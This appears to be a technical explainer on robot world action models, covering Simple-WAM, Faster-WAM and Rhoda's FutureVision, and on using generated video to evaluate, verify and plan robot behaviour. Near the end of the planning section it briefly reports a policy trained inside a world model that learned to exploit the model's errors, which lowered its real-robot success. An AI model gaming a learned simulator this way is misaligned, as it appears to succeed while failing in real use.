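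For the last row, the team held out one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks at a time. The model learned actions only from the other three groups, but it also learned to predict video of the held-out group. The version that generated the future could produce video of the new task and translate it into actions it had already learned. The other version's video model learned the same things, but its action module had no access to the video predictions, so the extra video training hardly helped.

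This is good evidence for the DVA's central idea, that a robot can learn what to do from video and learn separately how to move. But the videos showed the same simulated robot doing the missing tasks, and people's hands in web video are much harder to learn from.

*Faster-WAM* had reported the same weakness a month earlier. In its controlled comparison, a policy that generated video and actions together scored 66.3% on LIBERO-Plus, while one that skipped generating the future scored 49.1%. The two studies used the same generator and similar settings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of unrelated systems would be. On a real robot picking strawberries under new lighting, in front of new backgrounds or among unfamiliar objects, the policy that generated the future succeeded in 50 of 90 trials and the one that skipped it succeeded in 41. A difference that small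 could be due to chance.

### How one pass over noise can be enough

Zhou and colleagues then tested how much of the future the model had to generate. They took the version trained to generate the future and stopped its video model after a chosen number of its ten steps, without retraining the model or changing anything else. The action module kept using whatever the video model had computed by then.

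The first step provided almost all the benefit. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the policy with this step alone scored 26 points higher under changed conditions than the version that didn't generate the future, and 90 points higher on new tasks seen only in video. The nine later steps added at most 1.8 points in any test and made the policy slightly worse under changed conditions.

At that first step, the future frames are pure noise, so it may seem odd that they help at all. The explanation lies in what the model has learned to do with them. In training, it receives a mixture of the real future y and random noise ε, and learns to estimate ε − y. At the first step on the robot, its input for the future is just ε, which contains no information about y. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then:

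ε − E[y | current frame, instruction]

The second term is the average of all the futures that could follow from the current frame and the instruction. To estimate it, the model has to compute where the gripper and the cup are likely to go. Its internal layers do this during the first step, before any picture exists. The later steps narrow this to one future and fill in the details.

Suppose the gripper could equally well take the cup by the handle or by the rim. The action module reads the internal features, which can represent both grips, and produces actions for one of them over its own ten denoising steps. It doesn't read the average frame, which would show two half-transparent grippers that no arm could follow. *Foresight Without Seeing* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating forecasting from rendering.

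The video model needs an input that it has learned to turn into a prediction, and it was trained to do that with noise throughout pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained versions that filled the space for the future with zeros or learned values instead of noise, success on new tasks fell from 97% to about 10%.

Unfinished predictions have been useful in other systems too. On one benchmark, the best single setting for mimic-video had also been no denoising at all. In early experiments for *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026), features from one denoising step led to higher success than features from four. The paper suggests this is because very noisy video preserves the overall motion, while later steps concentrate on visual detail.

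However, Huang and colleagues found that the single pass helped much less. Adding it to a version of Fast-WAM raised the success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 53.6% to only 58.5%. The success rate rose to 76.7% when they also trained the video model to summarise how the robot's actions changed the scene. They used an older video generator and a different training procedure, which may explain why their results differ from those of Zhou and colleagues. A single pass probably helps most when the model has been trained for it.

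### Simple-WAM and Faster-WAM

Zhou and colleagues used their finding to build a policy called Simple-WAM. It runs the video model once, on the current frame and a future of pure noise, then reuses the result for every action step. During training, half of the examples have a future of pure noise, to match how the model runs on the robot, and the other half have the usual range of noise levels. On one group of LIBERO tasks, this mixture raised the average score across three tests from 90.8% to 94.2%.

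Simple-WAM scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 67.7% for generating the full future. It was 17 to 19 points better when the camera, background, image noise or starting pose changed. Zhou and colleagues think that the model generates a faulty future from an unfamiliar image, which then causes errors in the action module, and that pure noise avoids this because it contains no predictions. On LIBERO tasks seen only in video, Simple-WAM scored 73.6%, compared with 69.9% for full generation. In a similar test on RoboTwin, full generation did slightly better, at 47.3% compared with 44.5%.

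The team also tested the three policies on a real two-armed robot that stacked bowls, stored blocks and arranged objects in a given order. Each policy had 30 attempts per task. Each score is the average percentage of the task that the robot completed, so it is higher than the rate of complete success would be.

| Real-robot test | Skips the future | Generates the future | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
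| Familiar conditions | 87.6 | 87.0 | 85.3 |
| New lighting, layout or background | 25.2 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| 50 demonstrations per task instead of 200 | 37.2 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
| New task, seen only in video | 10.0 | 68.9 | 87.8 |

Under changed conditions, skipping future generation lowered performance by 43 points here, compared with 14 in simulation. A robot that does well in its developers' tests could fail when the lighting changes. Simple-WAM and full generation performed about equally in the first three rows. Simple-WAM's lead in the last row is too large to be likely by chance, but it comes from a single task.

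Faster-WAM also runs the video model once on a noisy future, and its action module uses the result at only eight of its 30 stages, which reduces the computation in each action step. On the same hardware, a prediction took 253 milliseconds, compared with 321 for Fast-WAM, which skips the future, and 560 for generating everything. Much of the time saved relative to Fast-WAM came from the faster action steps.

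Faster-WAM scored 73.6% on LIBERO-Plus, while an otherwise identical version trained without future frames scored 51.0%. This is the cleanest evidence that the future frames themselves caused the improvement. In the strawberry test under changed conditions, Faster-WAM succeeded in 64 of 90 trials.

Zhou and colleagues also tested π0.5, a VLA that had the benefit of extensive pretraining on robot data. It scored 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus, about five points above Simple-WAM, so these results don't show that video models are better than VLAs.

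### What this means for FutureVision

The experiments support Rhoda's decision to keep predicting the future while the robot works. A factory robot has to cope with new packaging and changing light, and skipping the prediction hurt performance a lot in conditions like these. The experiments give much less support for generating every clip in full. With the right kind of action module, stopping the prediction soon after it started usually worked as well or better, and took about a quarter of the computation.

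Rhoda can't stop its video model after one step, though, because its inverse dynamics model takes the finished frames as input, not the internal features. After one step, those frames would be at best a blurred average of possible futures. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) gives an idea of how imperfect input affects an inverse dynamics model, but it used a small model that predicts compact descriptions of images instead of video. Its inverse dynamics model recovered actions almost perfectly from clean descriptions. Accuracy declined gradually as noise increased, and collapsed once the noise was larger than the normal variation in the descriptions.

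FutureVision may still need fewer steps than most video generators. Its clips last only about half a second, and Leapfrog Inference gives the model the movement the arm is already making. If the gripper is on its way to the handle, there are few plausible futures to average, so even an early estimate could be fairly sharp. Rhoda could test this by measuring how accurate the translated movements are after each step.

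The alternative is to replace the translator with an action module that reads the video model's features. If the video model took five steps and 200 milliseconds per clip (assumed figures), stopping after one step would save up to 160 milliseconds and let the robot react sooner. Rhoda could instead use that time to run a video model that takes five times as long per step. This could matter a great deal, because the DreamZero paper found that larger video models produced better video and better actions. A better model should also make a better guess after one step, so this finding doesn't show that the robot needs finished video.

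None of the studies tested a system quite like Rhoda's. They adapted Wan2.2-5B or a similar bidirectional generator, whereas Rhoda trained a causal model from scratch. The studies' action modules read the generator's internal features, and most of the trials were in simulation. Zhou and colleagues say their conclusions may not hold for larger models or models pretrained on robot data.

Under changed conditions, Zhou and colleagues and the Faster-WAM team both compared skipping video generation with generating video and actions together. Neither tested Yuan and colleagues' version that finishes the video first, which is the closest to the DVA. Errors in the video could do more harm in that design, because the translator has only the finished clip to work from. But a clear picture could also help the translator, as results from the RoboTwin placement tasks suggest.

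The nearest substitute is LingBot-VA, which Zhou and colleagues tested separately. It scored 70.5% on LIBERO-Plus, below Simple-WAM. On RoboTwin, with ten demonstrations per task, it scored only 3.9%, compared with 33.9% for π0.5. LingBot-VA had outperformed π0.5 in its developers' own tests, which also used ten demonstrations. One test measured progress and the other complete success, but the reversal is large enough to warrant caution about how little data this design needs.

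Full generation still has practical advantages. Rhoda can keep its translator when it changes the video model, whereas an action module that reads the model's features would need retraining. Predicting 30 seconds ahead also requires complete clips, because the model uses each clip as the history for the next.

Generating a complete future also helps a robot choose between plans. Cosmos Policy can generate several possible outcomes, estimate how well each would turn out and pick the best, which raised its success rate on difficult tasks. People can also inspect a finished clip. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) found that differences between the predicted and real outcomes often coincided with mistakes such as a failed grasp. Simple-WAM learns new tasks from video without action data about as well as models that generate a complete future, so generating one isn't an advantage there.

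To find out whether FutureVision needs to generate video while it works, Rhoda would have to train two policies from its causal video model, using the same robot recordings. One would generate each predicted clip in full and translate it into robot actions. The other would run the video model once and pass its features to an action module. Both should have the same time per prediction, so the second could use a larger video model. Rhoda would then test both on a job such as unpacking bearings, with boxes, lighting and camera positions that don't appear in the recordings.

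The test would have to be long. If one policy completed 95% of cycles without help and the other 98%, Rhoda would need about 590 cycles from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two minutes per cycle, that is about 20 hours for each policy.

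## Using generated video to check what a robot will do

FutureVision's video model can generate video of an entire job while the robot stands still. It predicts half a second of video, adds those frames to its context as if the cameras had captured them, and then predicts the next half-second. Sixty predictions make a 30-second rollout, which here means one run of the policy inside generated video.

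If a bearing disappears from one predicted clip during live control, the next camera frames show it again. In a generated rollout, the bearing stays missing because every later prediction builds on a scene without it. The real frames also eventually drop out of the context. A context of 300 frames at 20 frames a second covers 15 seconds, so during the second half of a 30-second rollout it contains only generated video.

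### Debugging, comparing models and checking safety

Rhoda's technical post describes using these rollouts for debugging, since developers can watch what a model would try without using a robot. The post also compares three models by having each generate video from the same starting frames. Any difference between the videos comes from the models or from the random noise each prediction starts with. Several rollouts per model would help tell which is responsible.

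Rhoda also makes the much stronger claim that generated rollouts help to verify safe behaviour. One difficulty is that the same model supplies both the robot's decisions and the world's response. If it wrongly predicts that a cardboard flap will open at a light touch, it will generate video of the robot touching the flap lightly and the flap opening. Comparing three models has the same weakness, because the one whose predictions are most over-optimistic may look best.

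Most researchers avoid this by using a separate, action-conditioned world model. It takes the robot's commands as input and predicts what the cameras will show, so researchers can test several policies in the same simulated world.

A video-only rollout also leaves out the inverse dynamics model, so it can't show an error such as the real gripper closing two centimetres from its position in the video. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) describes a check for world action models that generate video and actions together. An inverse dynamics model estimates the motion in the video, and the system compares that motion with the proposed actions. The paper notes that agreement shows only that the video and actions are consistent with each other, and that the real scene may still not follow the video. The check would be even less informative here, because FutureVision derives its actions from the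 video.

### How errors build up

If each half-second prediction had a 99% chance of containing no important error, a 30-second rollout would have only a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰). *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy declines over 40 seconds by comparing generated robot videos with real recordings. For the video generator Wan 2.2, similarity to the real frames fell from 14.4 decibels in the first eight seconds to 10.1 in the last eight, which means the squared error per pixel became about 2.7 times as large. Models that made plausible short clips often lost track of objects or let the viewpoint drift later in the video.

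The team gave a smaller model, Wan 2.1, a memory that always kept the first frame, along with samples of its recent and older history. This raised similarity in the last eight seconds from 13.4 to 17.4 decibels. Rhoda's long context might help in the same way, but only if it keeps some real frames.

Ma and colleagues found that video models with steadier backgrounds tended to be worse at predicting what robots would achieve, partly because a motionless video scores high for stability even though the robot in it follows none of its commands.

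### Why a model may predict success too often

Robot recordings mostly show an operator doing the job well, so they contain few missed grasps. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, found that models trained on such recordings most often failed by showing a success that didn't happen. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the problem, using a simulator to establish the true outcomes. Its baseline model showed failed grasps as successful. By the paper's fitted line, a policy that succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time in the generated video. The paper's training method cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

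The model's video may also not reflect the command that should cause the failure, according to a benchmark result that *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) cites.

Training the video model on failures helps. Yin and colleagues let a robot play with objects by itself for up to eight hours at a time and collected 30 hours of grasps, slips and collisions. *ProWorld* (2026) adds simulated failures to the training data. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), Tu, Wang and colleagues altered the commands from successful recordings, for example by changing when the gripper closes, and rewarded the model for videos that plausibly followed the altered commands. Rhoda has not said how many failures its video model trains on.

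Developers who watch only one rollout can miss a likely failure even if the model's probabilities are accurate. If 5% of possible futures end badly, a single rollout has a 95% chance of not showing the problem. Developers would need 59 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it. At twice real-time speed, each 30-second rollout takes 15 seconds, so 59 would take about 15 minutes on one machine. For the same chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, they would need about 3,000 rollouts, which would take 12 and a half hours. More rollouts won't help if the model never generates the failure.

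### How closely predicted and real success rates agree

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes one of the largest tests of this approach. Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo 2 to predict the views from four cameras, given the robot's planned positions. Eight versions of a VLA then controlled a two-armed robot inside the generated video for eight seconds at a time, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded.

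The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies well but underestimated how often they succeeded, which is the opposite of the usual bias. This may be because faults in the video spoiled attempts that would have worked, such as when an object appeared from nowhere during a grasp.

The team also tested its best policy with new backgrounds, unfamiliar objects and soft toys added as distractions. Across these changes, the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, where 1 means the results lie exactly on a rising straight line. The table compares this with later studies.

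| Study | What it compared | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | One policy under several changes to the scene | 0.86 |
| Yin and colleagues | 18 policies | 0.88 |
| *ProWorld* | Three policies on four tasks | 0.95 |
| Tu and colleagues | Six policies in 90 sessions each | 0.98 |

The last result comes from an easier test. Tu and colleagues replayed commands recorded on real robots instead of having a policy react to generated frames, so errors in the video couldn't change the robot's next action.

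Predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate strongly with the real ones. If three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time and the simulator predicts 50%, 65% and 80%, the correlation is 1, although the first prediction is off by 30 points. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made tasks easier than they really were. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, identifies ranking policies as the main value of this kind of evaluation. Ranking helps developers choose which version to try on a robot, but a safety decision depends on the actual failure rate.

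Generated video is better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. Google DeepMind's team generated scenes with hazards and watched what its policy did. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team saw the same unsafe behaviour when it rebuilt these scenes with real props. This is good support for using video to look for problems, but the team doesn't report how many real hazards the simulator missed.

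### What a half-second clip can reveal

The clip that FutureVision generates just before the robot moves is more reliable than a long rollout because it starts from real frames. It could show that the gripper is about to miss a bearing, or that the arm is heading for someone's hand.

The generated clip leaves very little time to act on it. If it takes 200 milliseconds to compute, only its last 300 milliseconds are still in the future when it arrives. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 15 centimetres in that time. A person needs roughly 250 milliseconds just to react to something they see, so the check would have to be automatic. It would also have to fit into the clip's slack, which is at most 100 milliseconds at that computing speed.

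Another option is to keep the clip and compare it with what the cameras show as the robot moves. In *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, Qin, Tan and Wang (2026) trained a detector to do this in simulation. Given a failed attempt and a successful one, it rated the failed one as more suspicious 99.2% of the time. When the detector raised an alarm, a vision-language model compared the predicted frame with the real one and wrote a short correction, such as "pick up the cup".

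The corrections raised success rates only slightly, from 97.85% to 98.10% on LIBERO, or about one extra success in 400 attempts, and from 72.60% to 72.98% on LIBERO-Plus. Qin and colleagues note that policies train on successful demonstrations, so their predictions are unreliable once something has gone wrong. This kind of alarm may be more useful for stopping the robot than for correcting its actions.

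Simply comparing predicted frames with real ones can miss a robot that is stuck. On some tasks in *Is the Future Compatible?*, the predicted frames matched the real ones better in failed attempts than in successful ones, because the robot had stopped making progress in the failed attempts and a motionless scene is easy to predict.

### Planning by branching

Generated video can also help a robot choose between plans. Wooten told Koetsier that the model could solve a puzzle by generating a tree of possible solutions, picking one that works and turning it into movements. He compared ordinary control to acting subconsciously, and this branching to deliberate reasoning.

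The tree grows quickly, since three options at each of five steps give 3⁵ = 243 complete plans. If each 30-second plan takes 15 seconds to generate, generating them all separately would take about an hour on one machine. Generating shared early steps only once or dropping bad branches would reduce this a lot.

Rhoda has published no test of branching, but Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, tested a related method. It works in four steps:

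1. A vision-language model proposes a movement, such as carrying a can to a point above a basket.
2. An action-conditioned world model generates video of the result.
3. The vision-language model looks for problems in the video, such as a collision, and corrects the target.
4. The world model generates the results of several nearby targets, and the robot carries out the one that the vision-language model ranks highest.

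The table gives success rates in per cent, with and without the generated video.

| Test | Same planner without video | World Action Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Two familiar tasks in a row | 42.0 | 72.0 |
| Objects in new positions | 37.7 | 82.0 |
| New tasks in simulation | 40.0 | 78.0 |
| New tasks on a real robot | 10.0 | 65.0 |

The real robot had to put a can into a basket. The planner's first ten attempts, made without video, all failed because the can hit the rim or fell outside. Zhang and colleagues trained the world model further on those ten failures. The model could then predict the collision, and the planner raised the gripper to avoid it. The robot succeeded in 26 of 40 trials. In six of the 14 failures, it still left too little room above the rim.

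Speed is the main obstacle. Generating one second of video took about 17 seconds, correcting a plan took about 30 seconds, and comparing nearby targets took two to three minutes, so the system planned only at the start of each part of a task. If Rhoda's model runs at twice real time, it would generate a second of video about 34 times as fast, but Rhoda hasn't disclosed the hardware it uses.

Rhoda would also need a reliable way to recognise which branch solves the puzzle. If each bad plan has a 10% chance of looking successful in the video, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten bad plans will. Checking more plans to find one that works in the video therefore also turns up more of the video model's mistakes. Yin and colleagues saw this when they tried to improve a policy inside a world model trained on demonstrations. The policy learned to exploit the model's errors, and its success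 rate on the real robot fell.

One way to choose a predicted future without a judge is to generate several and pick the one closest to their average. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, this raised the success rate from 90.2% to 93.0% on RoboTwin and from 66.6% to 67.3% on RoboCasa. This method helps little when most of the futures contain the same mistake.

### Protections that don't depend on the prediction

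A factory also needs safeguards that work when the generated video is wrong. Wooten said any robot on a factory or warehouse floor must have an emergency stop. The safety certification of Rhoda's industrial arms doesn't cover the model that controls them, so each installation needs its own safety assessment.

Emergency stops are one reason Rhoda chose wheels for its own robot. Wooten pointed out that a legged robot can fall over when someone stops it, and may land on a person. A wheeled base stays upright without having to balance.

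A moving base can still tip if it brakes too hard. Roughly, it stays upright if:

a < g × b ÷ h

Here a is the deceleration, g is 9.8 metres per second squared, h is the height of the robot's centre of mass, and b is how far ahead of it the front wheels are. If h is 80 centimetres and b is 25, the limit on a is about 3.1 metres per second squared, and a robot moving at one metre per second needs at least 16 centimetres to stop. Holding a heavy box in front moves the centre of mass forward. If that reduces b to 15 centimetres, the robot needs at least 27 centimetres to stop.
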